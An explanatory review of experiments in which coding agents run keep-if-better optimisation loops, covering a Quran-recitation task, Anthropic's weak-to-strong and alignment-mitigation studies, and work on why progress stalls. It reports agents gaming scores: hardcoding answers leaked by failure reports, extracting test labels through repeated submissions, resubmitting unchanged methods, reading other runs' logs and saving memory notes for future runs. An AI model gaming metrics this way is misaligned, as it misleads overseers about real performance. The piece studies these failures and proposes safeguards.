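In at least one published experiment, coding agents reduced a measured error to almost zero in under an hour. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* describes six runs of a loop that keeps a change only if it improves the result, tested on recordings of people reciting the Quran. These runs show how fast the measured error can fall. Six later runs with a held-out set show how much of such a reduction carries over to new recordings.

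### Finding verses in a transcript

The task comes from a Telegram bot that helps people memorise the Quran. A user recites from memory, and speech-recognition software turns the recording into Arabic text without vowel marks. A second program then has to work out which verses the person recited and which words of the transcript belong to each verse. It should also reject recordings that aren't recitations. The data set has 258 recordings from real users, of which 254 are recitations. The shortest has three words and the longest more than 400. The speakers repeat themselves, start again and skip verses.

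The score is the sum of three errors:

$$\text{score} = \text{detection error} + \text{split error} + \text{rejection error}$$

The detection error measures whether the program found the right set of verses, the split error is the share of words it put in the wrong verse, and the rejection error is the share of non-recitations it failed to reject. Every run began with a nearly blank file that rejected everything. That file has detection and split errors of 1 and a rejection error of 0, so it scores 2.0.

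The researchers gave the same instructions to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent had three runs on the same laptop, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour.

| Run | Experiments | Final score | Average cut per experiment | Hardcoded verse numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 13 | 0.0875 | 21% | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 12 | 0.0852 | 23% | 0 |
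| Claude 3 | 13 | 0.0621 | 23% | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 30 | 0.0061 | 18% | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 16 | 0.0101 | 28% | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.0050 | 24% | 41 |

The fourth column treats each run as a geometric fall from 2.0. For the third Codex run, this gives

$$1 - \left(\frac{0.0050}{2.0}\right)^{1/22} \approx 0.24$$

or 24% of the remaining error per experiment. That is very fast, partly because of the blank start, since almost any working program removes most of an error of 2.0. A loop that starts from good code has no such easy gains.

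By this measure the two agents were about equally fast. Codex reached much lower scores mainly because it continued for longer. The agents were supposed to stop after about 15 experiments without improvement, but Claude stopped earlier, with no more than four failed experiments in any run. It judged the remaining errors "structurally unwinnable" and refused to write special cases for single recordings.

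### Where the late fall came from

All six runs independently arrived at the same general method. The program standardises the spelling, uses short sequences of words to find the likely chapter, and then searches for the best alignment between the transcript and the text of the Quran. Claude's runs had ended by 13 experiments, with errors of 0.062 to 0.088, while Codex's runs were at 0.026 to 0.044 at that point. Codex's later experiments widened its lead to the tenfold difference between the final averages.

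Much of this late progress came from memorised answers. Every verse has a six-digit number, so the researchers checked for memorisation by counting the distinct six-digit numbers in each final program. Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41, and Claude's contained none. One Codex program had an entry that matched a particular garbled transcript and returned the correct verse. Another merged two verses if certain words were missing, a rule that fitted one recording. This was easy to do because the evaluator's failure report printed the correct verse numbers whenever the program missed them. The instructions did not prohibit what Codex did.

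The paper doesn't calculate how much each hardcoded number contributed to the late fall in the score, and a few of the numbers may be legitimate constants, such as chapter boundaries. But the fall is small enough that memorising could explain all of it. If the 254 recitations count equally, one that the program gets entirely wrong adds about 0.008 to the score. From experiment 13 to the end, a Codex run lowered its score by 0.016 to 0.039, equivalent to two to five such recitations. The last few points on a curve that seems to be heading for zero can therefore depend on a handful of examples.

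Two of the Codex runs had a lower error than the answer key. When the researchers ran the answer key through the evaluator, its error was about 0.008 instead of zero, because some of the labels were inconsistent with each other. A program that resolved those cases differently could score lower.

### The same task with held-out recordings

For the second study, the researchers made four changes at once. They left 151 recordings in the evaluation set and held out the other 107, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents that a held-out set existed, and isolated each run from the others. They scored the final programs themselves, using the held-out recordings.

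| Run | Experiments | Measured error | Held-out error | Held-out error without the rejection part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 12 | 0.0441 | 0.0796 | 0.0796 |
| Claude 2 | 7 | 0.0982 | 0.1534 | 0.1534 |
| Claude 3 | 8 | 0.0661 | 0.1306 | 0.1306 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.0075 | 0.0869 | 0.0869 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.0451 | 0.5882 | 0.0882 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0.0793 |

Two Codex runs brought the measured error below 0.01 even though hardcoded verse numbers had disappeared. Their code looked general but overfitted the evaluation set, so a search for hardcoded answers would not have revealed the overfitting.

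In the first Codex run, the measured error fell by 1.99 and the held-out error (the error on new recordings) fell by 1.91, so about 96% of the measured gain was real. But the remaining held-out error was nearly twelve times the measured error. When the measured error is close to zero, an overstatement that is small compared with the total gain can still make up most of the remaining error.

The late experiments seem to have neither helped nor hurt performance on the held-out recitations. The second Codex run stopped after eight experiments with a measured error of 0.0451, six times that of the first run, but did almost equally well on those recitations. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares separate runs. Scoring every intermediate program from one run on the held-out set would be a more direct test.

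The researchers had expected Codex's code to transfer badly. Instead, without the rejection part, its held-out error averaged 0.085 and hardly varied between runs, while Claude's averaged 0.121 and varied a lot. Claude's best run matched Codex's best, so Codex's advantage was mainly consistency. The two groups of runs overlapped, and with three runs per agent, even groups that didn't overlap would only just reach the conventional 5% significance level.

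A collaborator later ran two other coding tools, Cursor and Antigravity, three times each under less controlled conditions. Neither hardcoded any answers. Cursor ran only five to nine experiments at a time, never got the measured error below 0.29, and did better on the held-out recordings than on the evaluation set in every run.

The paper describes Claude as behaving like a "generalizer" and Codex like a "metric-maximizer", but warns against treating these as lasting traits, since each agent made a few runs on a single task and the two ran on different days. The experiments also don't show which of the four changes stopped the memorising. The paper's conclusion attributes this to the one paragraph that told the agents about the held-out set, but its earlier analysis is more careful. Withholding the answers removed what Codex had been copying, and that may have mattered more than that paragraph.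 Finding out would require runs that make one change at a time.

### One recording worth half a point

Most of the 0.5882 in the table comes from one mistake. The held-out set contained only two recordings that weren't recitations, and the second Codex program classified one of them as a recitation, which made its rejection error 0.5. Getting a held-out recitation entirely wrong adds about 0.019 to the error, so the single missed rejection counted as much as about 26 such failures.

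The evidence for one of the paper's predictions also depends on the missed rejection. The researchers predicted that Codex would have a much larger gap between measured and held-out error than Claude, and the average gaps were 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude. Without the missed rejection, Codex's average gap is 0.064, which isn't much larger than Claude's.

The bot's existing program, which its developers had built by hand over several months, had an error of 0.760 on the held-out recordings, against 0.079 for the best agent-written program. The paper describes this as a tenfold improvement, but 0.5 of the old program's error came from failing to reject one of the two non-recitations. On detection and splitting alone, the errors are 0.26 and 0.079, a factor of about three.

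| | Old program | Best agent-written program |
|---|---|---|
| Verses detected | 82.9% | 94.3% |
| Words in the right verse | 91.1% | 97.8% |
| Non-recitations rejected | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Score | 0.760 | 0.079 |

A threefold reduction is still a large gain for a run of at most an hour, and the old program had the advantage of being tuned on about 20 of the same recordings. But its developers had never tried to optimise this score, and the researchers picked the winning program by its held-out result, which makes 0.079 slightly optimistic. Nobody asked a human expert to write a program under the same conditions, so the result doesn't show that agents are better than people at this task. The loop did produce a useful program, which now runs in the bot. If it fails, the bot switches back to the old one.

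The researchers also tried to combine Codex's alignment with Claude's stricter test for what counts as a recitation. The combined program rejected a recording if either agent's code did, and its error was higher, at 0.098, because it rejected real recitations.

Both agents flagged the same recording in the evaluation set as probably mislabeled and declined to fit it. A human reviewer later confirmed the mistake, and with that label fixed, the answer key has a measured error of exactly zero. Optimizing for the lowest possible error would have rewarded learning the wrong label.

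### Leaks between runs and five design rules

Isolating the runs was harder than the researchers expected. In the first attempt at the second study, a Codex run used the shared version-control database to read the logs of earlier runs and the unfinished program of a Claude run. Claude twice used its long-term memory feature to save advice for "future runs on this repo". No later run received the advice, but only because the researchers never reused a folder. Neither agent had broken a stated rule. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs, published their logs and started again.

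They drew five rules from these failures:

1. Score the final program on data the loop never touches, and report how far this differs from the measured error.
2. Let failure reports show the input and the program's answer, but never the correct answer.
3. Start every run in a fresh copy of the project, with no shared history, logs from other runs or test data on the disk.
4. Check the agent's own memory and settings, which can carry information from one run to the next.
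5. Report each part of a combined score separately, and write down hypotheses before the runs.

The first rule detects an overstatement, and the next three remove ways of producing one. The last rule would have prevented the confusion over the missed rejection. The six runs in the first study also shared a version-control database, so one run could in principle have read another's work. However, copying from Claude would not have given Codex its hardcoded answers.

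### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

A much larger experiment had a similar outcome. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by the AI company Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude agents to improve weak-to-strong supervision. This means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters, and the strong student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

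The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the same student's performance when trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap. The error to drive to zero is the unrecovered share, $1 - \text{PGR}$. At zero, the student still makes mistakes, but no more than if it had learned from correct labels.

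Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, which cut the unrecovered share from 77% to 3%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, and computing and model access cost about $18,000. The human figure is a baseline for existing methods and not an equal comparison, since the two researchers spent far fewer hours and did not try to invent new methods.

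Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, shared its findings and code with the others, and chose what to try instead of following a strict keep-if-better rule. Wen and colleagues found that prescribing a sequence of steps made the agents perform worse, because they could no longer test an idea with little compute before starting a full training run. Giving each agent a different, vague starting direction helped a lot. Without one, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), recovered a little less than three times the human share.

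Some of the successful methods were simple. One, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them. A more elaborate method scored 0.93. It extracted a signal from inside the strong model that indicated which answer was better, and gave more weight to examples where this signal agreed with the teacher. It then adjusted the student so that the order of the two answers didn't affect its judgement, and averaged 16 versions trained with different seeds.

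### How the agents gamed the score

The agents never saw the test labels, but they could submit predictions and get a score as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set. The 0.97 was therefore measured on a heavily reused evaluation set, although part of that set came from different sources than the training data.

Some agents exploited the unlimited scoring directly. They identified the five examples they were least sure about, then learned the correct labels for those by changing one prediction at a time, as the lookup table did in the coin-toss example. Others trained a model with many random seeds and used the best-scoring one to train the next generation.

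On two further tasks, the agents found ways to avoid the problem. In one, the student had to judge answers to math problems, and an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right. In the other, the student had to judge whether programs were correct, and the agents wrote tests and ran the programs. They also grouped the programs by which language model had written them, and found that some groups were correct more often. These shortcuts also worked on the harder test problems, so testing on harder examples of the same kind would not have exposed them.

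The researchers had predicted none of these exploits, and when they patched one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. With any looser limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same exploits. Anthropic states that the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries, which removes the known cases but does not correct for the winner's curse.

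### Transfer to other tasks and to production

To check whether the methods worked elsewhere, Wen and colleagues applied two of the best from the chat task to math and coding. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods.

| | Chat (used in the search) | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Not stated | 0.75 | Below zero |

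The best method kept almost all of its score on math and about half on coding, where it still recovered twice as much as the human baseline. The second method made the student worse than its teacher on coding. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code. These results are good evidence that the agents had found at least one real improvement, and that a score of 0.97 on one task is a poor guide to the score on another.

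A trial in Anthropic's own training system went less well. The researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using data on which answers people find helpful. They gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they extracted the model's own preferences too crudely for the method to use.

The two accounts differ on which method failed in the production trial. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective" method, whereas the technical report identifies it as one that scored 0.78 on the chat task. That method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the labels accordingly. If the technical report is right, nobody has published a production test of the method that scored 0.97, and the failed trial is weaker evidence against that method than the summary suggests.

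### A follow-up with a hidden benchmark

Anthropic applied several of these lessons in its next experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety training. For each behaviour, five agents shared three to five benchmarks and had up to 48 hours. The agents could train the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU for each proposal.

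For each benchmark, the loop measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a proposal closed, then combined the results with a geometric mean. Closing 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks gives 32%, compared with 55% for an ordinary average, so an agent gains little by excelling on two benchmarks and neglecting the third. A proposal also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw any test examples, and one additional benchmark stayed hidden from them entirely.

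Under these conditions the measured error rarely came close to zero. In the first version of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the agents closed 96% of the distance for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) after 44 proposals, but only 26% for flattery after 221. Most of the results for other behaviours were between 39% and 82%.

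For all ten behaviours, however, the top-scoring method also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise, which supports the earlier team's advice to use several data sets during the search.

Gaming the score became rare. A monitor read the code before each run, and a second check afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

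For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that the researchers worked on, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores, and the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The result is more fairly read as showing the advantage of improving an idea through repeated testing.

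Finally, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This time the score came from Petri, an automated audit that puts a model into situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The agent could only write training data, and with about 2,400 examples it closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score. The version that Anthropic released had closed 72%. The loop had optimised for the same audit that produced these figures, so the true difference may be larger.

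## Experiments on why progress slows

Most long runs improve the score quickly at first and slowly later. The slowdown could have any of three causes. The score may be close to its floor, with little excess error left to remove. The easy changes may be gone, while harder ones would still help. Or the agent may keep proposing the same few ideas when it could find better ones. An operator should stop a loop that has reached its floor, but a loop whose agent repeats itself may only need a fresh start. Experiments are needed to tell the three cases apart, because the score curve can look the same in all of them.

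### Varied wording, repeated ideas

He et al. tracked the kinds of changes an agent makes over many iterations. In their main experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 edited four machine learning pipelines for 300 iterations each, with five minutes per run. They tracked the variety of the edits for up to 500 iterations.

| Task | Score the loop optimised | Audit tests | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small language model | Loss on similar text | Two other text collections | Wikipedia text |
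| Instruction tuning | How often the model's answers beat a reference | General knowledge, following precise instructions | New instructions, same judging |
| Maths training | School maths problems | Science questions, harder maths | Another set of simple word problems |
| Prompt writing | Easy science questions | Harder science questions, common sense | Another set of science questions |

They measured variety in both wording and ideas. For wording, they compared the text of the 20 most recently kept edits, pair by pair, and calculated how much of one edit would have to change to turn it into the other. For ideas, they used a one-sentence description of each edit's purpose. Software converted these descriptions to lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and grouped them into clusters. They then counted the clusters that had gained a member in the last 20 iterations.

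Over 500 iterations, the variety in wording hardly changed, but the number of active clusters fell by 50% to 70% on all four tasks. In the pretraining task, the agent made a broad mix of changes to the optimizer, the architecture and the data in the first 50 or so iterations. By iteration 200, 74% of the kept edits adjusted the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule. In one run, the agent lengthened the warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises) from 200 steps to 240 at iteration 257, then shortened it to 220 at iteration 289. The loop kept both edits as improvements, so it may well have been fitting noise by then.

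Progress slowed over the same period. On instruction tuning, the loop made 80% of its final gain in about the first 154 of 300 iterations, so later iterations each added about a quarter as much, on average, as earlier ones. Across the four tasks, only 38% to 49% of the in-loop gain carried over to the audit tests.

For comparison, He and colleagues collected edits that the same model had written in the first iteration, and had a loop try them at random, regardless of earlier results. These edits gained about half as much as the agent inside the loop, but 74% to 81% of that gain carried over to the audit tests. There, they achieved 81% to 98% of the agent's gain. Responding to earlier results therefore helped the agent mainly on the score it was optimising.

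### A remedy that widens the search

He and colleagues then changed the loop to work against repetition:

1. The agent proposes several changes at once instead of one.
2. The loop sorts the proposals into kinds, such as optimizer or data changes, and favours the neglected ones. If half of the last 20 kept edits changed the optimizer and 5% changed the data, a data edit gets ten times the weight of an optimizer edit.
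3. It discards any proposal whose description closely resembles one of the last 200 kept edits.
4. It picks one of the remaining proposals at random, using the weights, and keeps the change if the score improves.
5. Every ten iterations, it compares the in-loop gain with the audit gain. If the gap is too large, it restores the last version with an acceptable gap and notifies the agent, without revealing any audit scores.

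The average share of the gain that carried over rose from 0.44 to 0.79 on the audit tests. The last step uses those tests, so the blind tests are a fairer measure. On the blind tests, the share rose from 0.41 to 0.74. It reached 0.67 with the steps that widen the search and no audit, and 0.62 with the audit step alone. Simply making the model's output more random hardly helped.

The table shows the gain inside the loop followed by the gain on the audit tests.

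| Task | Plain loop | Random edits | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (loss, natural-log units) | 0.142 / 0.058 | 0.073 / 0.057 | 0.139 / 0.108 |
| Instruction tuning (points) | 8.9 / 4.1 | 4.1 / 3.3 | 8.8 / 7.0 |
| Maths training (points) | 11.7 / 4.4 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 11.5 / 8.5 |
| Prompt writing (points) | 9.4 / 4.6 | 5.0 / 4.0 | 9.3 / 7.6 |

The remedy for repetition, which made the agent's ideas more varied, did not make the measured error fall further or faster. On instruction tuning, the loop with the remedy took 163 iterations to reach the level that the plain loop reached in 154. If repetition had been limiting the in-loop score, more varied ideas should have improved it. Either the useful changes were running out on these tasks anyway, or the remedy blocked about as many good edits as it added. Repetition seems to have hurt results on the audit tests instead, where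 the gain nearly doubled with the remedy.

The plain loop showed no sign of correcting itself in a longer run. In instruction tuning, the share that carried over fell from 0.46 after 300 iterations to 0.31 after 1,000. With the remedy, it was still 0.74 at 1,000 iterations. Each of these longer runs used a single seed.

### Whether the audit tests measure the right ability

A low share could also mean that the loop made a real but narrow improvement, such as one that helps with school maths but not with science questions.

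He and colleagues checked this with edits whose value they already knew. Twelve published improvements to training recipes carried over almost fully, with an average share of 0.93, while eight edits designed to exploit quirks of the evaluation set averaged 0.11. The audit tests can therefore distinguish broad improvements from tricks. But the published improvements became popular because they help almost everywhere, so they don't show how a real but narrow improvement would score. The researchers also ran this check on only two of the four tasks, pretraining and maths.

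The blind tests are more convincing on this point because some of them are much closer to what the loop optimised. The instruction-tuning blind test used new instructions with the same judging, and the plain loop's share was 0.42. The maths blind test used another set of simple word problems, and the share was 0.35. Both shares are slightly lower than on the audit tests, so a change of subject can't explain most of the loss.

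The shares are rough estimates, because a point may be harder to gain on one test than on another, and some of the gap is due to the winner's curse. Comparisons between methods on the same tests are more reliable, and in those the remedy has a large advantage.

### Repetition without any selection

In a keep-if-better loop, the acceptance rule can also cause repetition. If only optimizer edits still improve the score, the loop keeps only those, and the agent sees a history full of them. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed this influence in *Mutation Without Variation* by accepting every valid change.

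In one experiment, researchers asked a language model to modify a short program that steers an agent around a grid, then to modify the result, and so on for 300 steps. They ran 150 of these chains, one for each combination of 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. To separate structure from detail, they also reduced each program to a skeleton, with placeholders for specific actions and directions. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left" and "if there is a hazard to the right, move forward" have the same skeleton.

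The median chain visited about 10 skeletons in 300 steps, and many chains ended up alternating between a few programs, sometimes only two. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, visited about 143 skeletons from the same starting programs, so the model had many other structures available.

The number of skeletons a chain visited varied with the wording of the request and the choice of model. With a request for "exploratory modifications", the same model visited 140 skeletons on average, about as many as the classical operator. With a request for "a small mutation", it averaged 1.7. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed on a single skeleton in some chains, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 225. However, Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once per request.

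The experiment shows that a language model can return to the same structures even without a score that rewards them, but not how often this happens in research code. The toy language has very few building blocks, and the model saw only the current program, so it couldn't detect that it was repeating itself. A research agent can consult its log and has a goal to work towards. The results for different requests also suggest that changing the instructions is an easy first thing to try.

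### Predicting which change will help

Even an agent with varied ideas wastes runs if it can't tell which ideas are promising. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) tested this ability on public logs from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind published results. The test used 366 pairs of proposed changes from 39 tasks. In 296 pairs, the two changes started from the same code, and one had helped while the other had not. In the other 70, both had helped, and the task was to pick the one with the larger gain.

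A language model judge read both proposals, without their results or any record of earlier attempts, and picked the better one. It judged each pair in both orders, and its verdict counted only if the two answers agreed. Early in a run, 82.8% of its verdicts were right. Once three or more successful changes had accumulated, only 56.9% were right, not much better than chance. The judge gave a consistent verdict on 76% of the early pairs and 85% of the late ones, so it hadn't become more cautious.

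Ji and Ding's remedy adds a comparison before each run and a short, selective memory:

1. The agent proposes five changes.
2. For each one, the loop looks up earlier attempts at similar changes and shows them to the judge, with one line for each attempt and whether it worked.
3. The judge compares every pair of proposals in both orders.
4. The loop runs the proposal with the most wins and adds the result to its records.

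With this memory, the judge's accuracy on the late pairs rose to 83.5%, compared with 70.8% when it saw the full history and 80.9% when it saw a summary of the history. The memory also made the judge decline more pairs, but that accounts for little of the gain. On the late pairs that it decided both with and without the memory, its accuracy rose from 63.4% to 82.5%. The outcomes of late changes were therefore still largely predictable for a judge with the right information. The cause of the original decline is less certain, because late decisions differ from early ones in more than the number of accumulated changes.

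Ji and Ding then tested the remedy in 4,000 training runs of up to 30 minutes each. They used three loops, each with 100 experiments and five seeds. On Karpathy's language-model task, they added the parts of the remedy one at a time.

| Version of the loop | Average improvement in the score |
|---|---|
| Propose one change and run it | 7.1% |
| Propose five and run the first | 6.9% |
| Propose five and let the judge choose | 8.4% |
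| The same, with the memory | 10.7% |

Having more ideas didn't help until there was a way to choose between them. In the other two loops, the full remedy raised the improvement in image-classification accuracy from 2.1% to 2.9%, and the reduction in forecasting error from 40.1% to 54.0%. Much of the advantage in forecasting came in the second half, after experiment 50, when the error fell by another 17.7 points with the remedy and 4.1 points without it.

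The comparison counts training runs but not the computation used by the judge, which makes 20 comparisons per experiment. This overhead is small when a run takes half an hour of GPU time, but not when a test takes five seconds. The gains are also measured on the scores that the loops optimised, so some of the extra improvement may not carry over to new data.

### Evidence of a floor

The clearest sign of a floor is that different methods stop at the same score. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared four search methods on a 26-circle packing puzzle, and all four final scores were within $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$ of one another. This is strong evidence of a floor but not proof, because methods that use the same language model could all stop at the same solution even if a better one exists.

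When runs of the same agent on the same task stop at different scores, the worse ones can't have reached the best achievable score. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming puzzle. The runs levelled off for long stretches and ended with scores between 68.3 and 100.0. Someone who saw only the worst run could easily have mistaken 68.3 for the best achievable score.

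Agents can wrongly conclude that no further improvement is possible. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was speeding up a program for a simulated processor. At 1,710 clock cycles, it announced that it had reached "the practical limit of this machine configuration", and it ended most of its later turns without proposing anything. It eventually got down to 1,644 cycles, and a team of agents running the same model reached 1,077. Zhang and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a group of agents made its last improvement after 231 million tokens but continued to a billion. In 98% of the last 1,500 sessions, the agents didn't use a single tool.

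### Evidence that the easy changes are gone

As the easy changes run out, fewer proposals help and each success brings less, as happened in the AutoSOTA logs. In the first two iterations, 70% of changes helped, with an average gain of 3.6%. From the sixth iteration on, 43% helped, with an average gain of 0.3%. The expected gain per trial therefore fell about twentyfold, mostly because the successes got smaller. The power-law model describes this kind of decline.

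In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent through about 100 experiments on the design of an image classifier. The agent's first change removed 71% of the error on the initial data set. Four of the first six proposals succeeded, with an average gain of 5.7 percentage points. Six of the last 29 proposals in the first phase succeeded, with an average gain of 0.17 points.

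The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers and explicitly allowed it to change the code. Until then, 95% of its proposals had only changed settings, but now 76% changed the code. Accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%, which removed 30% of the remaining error. The agent had apparently run out of easy gains from changing settings while the error was still well above its floor. This was one run in which several things changed at once, so it can't show whether the papers or the new instructions caused the improvement.

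A falling success rate alone doesn't prove that the easy improvements are gone, because an agent that repeats itself would also produce fewer useful proposals, even if many remained.

### Evidence that the agent is the problem

Tan and colleagues separated these explanations by taking runs that had levelled off on a programming-contest puzzle and continuing each in two ways, with 30 more proposals per agent. In one, the agents kept their conversations and all their earlier programs. In the other, fresh agents started with only the run's best program.

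| Agents | Gain with history | Cost | Gain with a fresh start | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| Four working separately | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| Four sharing their programs | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

Both versions had the same floor and the same possible improvements, and differed only in the agents' history, so the history must have caused part of the slowdown. Agents that started fresh also made larger changes, with a median of 40 edited lines in their first ten proposals, compared with 6 for agents that kept their history. There were only three repeats of each version and the results varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

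The history doesn't explain all of the slowdown. In longer runs on the same puzzle, Tan and colleagues restarted the team three times, and the average gains after the restarts were 11.2%, 4.8% and 1.7%. The agents were equally fresh each time, so the shrinking gains suggest a shortage of easy changes or an approaching limit. On Karpathy's task, the three restarts lowered the average score from 0.975 to 0.965, 0.964 and then 0.961 bits per byte. A single agent with the same budget and no restarts reached 0.980.

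Cai and colleagues tested a milder version that clears the conversation but keeps the files. Across 11 tasks, this raised the average result from 0.45 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the worst and best results on each task. When they also split the run into parallel branches from time to time and continued from the best one, the average rose to 0.71. In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, Qu and Lu (2026) had a second loop rewrite the first loop's search procedure, which made the improvement on Karpathy's benchmark five times as large. They attribute this to breaking the agent's fixed search patterns.

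Deleting the history spares the model from rereading everything it has tried, and so does consulting a record of it, as Ji and Ding's judge does. The judge's results suggest that a few relevant records are better than either the full history or none, at least for choosing between proposals.

Other studies found no general benefit from variety. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks and found no significant association between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that unusual proposals were often a sign of failure, while the strongest models made local refinements to promising solutions. An agent that is steadily refining a good program can look as repetitive as one that is stuck, so an operator can't distinguish them by counting distinct ideas.

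The benefit of variety may depend on the stage of the run. *FML-bench* also found that greedy search tends to do better when improvements are plentiful, and broader search when they are rare. An operator could therefore let the agent refine one program while gains come easily, then try a fresh agent once they become rare. If several fresh agents also fail to improve the program, repetition is less likely to be the cause of the stall, and the operator can allow new kinds of change before concluding that the loop has reached its floor.

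## Reported runs on model-training code

Progress also slows in published runs that people started for practical purposes. Karpathy's are the best known, and his figures are detailed enough to calculate the average gain per experiment.

### Karpathy's runs

*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports two sessions from March 2026, both starting at 0.9979 bits per byte. The agent reached 0.9773 after 89 experiments in one session and 0.9697 after 126 in the other. The longer session is probably the 10.5-hour one on a single H100 GPU whose log adlrocha describes in *Auto-research*, since 126 five-minute runs take exactly that long.

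The average gain was about 0.0002 per experiment in both sessions, but the agent began the second by reapplying changes that had worked in the first: halving the batch size, adding a ninth layer, letting only one layer in five attend to the whole context, and altering a constant in the model's encoding of word positions. If these brought the score back to about 0.9773, the second session's new ideas gained only 0.0076, and their gain per experiment was about a quarter of the first session's. The best new ideas were changes to weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update, and to the size of the random starting weights. A 5% warm-up helped in the first session but not in the second.

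The third run was much larger. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that an agent tried about 700 changes on nanochat, Karpathy's project for training a small chatbot from scratch. The run took two days (Fortune, 2026). About 20 of the changes improved a 12-layer model, and their gains added up. The same changes cut the time to train a 24-layer model to the quality of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

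About one trial in 35 produced a change worth keeping. The average kept change shortened training by 0.6%, or 40 seconds, and the average trial shortened it by about one second. According to the software company Apidog, later changes from autoresearch cut the time to 1.65 hours, 18% below the original 2.02. These changes improved two parts of the architecture, one that mixes in information from previous tokens and one that subtracts a middle layer's output.

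### What a small fall in loss is worth

The longer of the two sessions lowered the loss by 2.8%. The lowest loss achievable in five minutes is unknown but well above zero, so the agent removed a much larger share of the error that could be removed. That share would be 29% if the lowest achievable loss were 0.90, and 14% if it were 0.80.

Small reductions in loss are also hard to achieve by adding compute, because loss typically falls slowly as training compute grows. If the lowest achievable loss were 0.80 and a hundredfold increase in compute halved the excess above it, matching the agent's gain with compute alone would take nearly three times as much compute.

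The time to reach GPT-2 quality is easier to interpret because it holds quality fixed and measures training time. nanochat's *Leaderboard* document defines it as the time eight H100s need to train a model that beats GPT-2 on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. Saving 0.22 hours on eight GPUs saves about 1.8 GPU-hours per training run. If each of the 700 trials took five minutes on one GPU, the search used about 58 GPU-hours, which would take about 33 training runs to recover. For a model that takes the same eight GPUs a week to train, a single run would save more GPU time than the search used, provided the changes still help at that size.

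The result on the 24-layer model is also stronger evidence than the loop's own score. The loop chose its changes by how well a 12-layer model scored on one validation text. A change that only suited that text, or scored well by luck, should have done little for a model twice as deep on different tests. The 11% saving is therefore largely free of the winner's curse, although CORE scores also vary between training runs.

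Another user's public log shows why the loop's own score needs this kind of check. In *Run Karpathy's auto research continuously to optimize a model* (2026), an agent lowered the score from 1.1186 to 1.0387 on A100 GPUs. Two of its first three changes, a higher learning rate and a smaller batch, produced three quarters of the improvement. The best score came from a run that completed more training steps than usual in its five minutes, so part of the improvement may be due to a faster machine rather than a better training recipe.

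### Specialist agents on three training tasks

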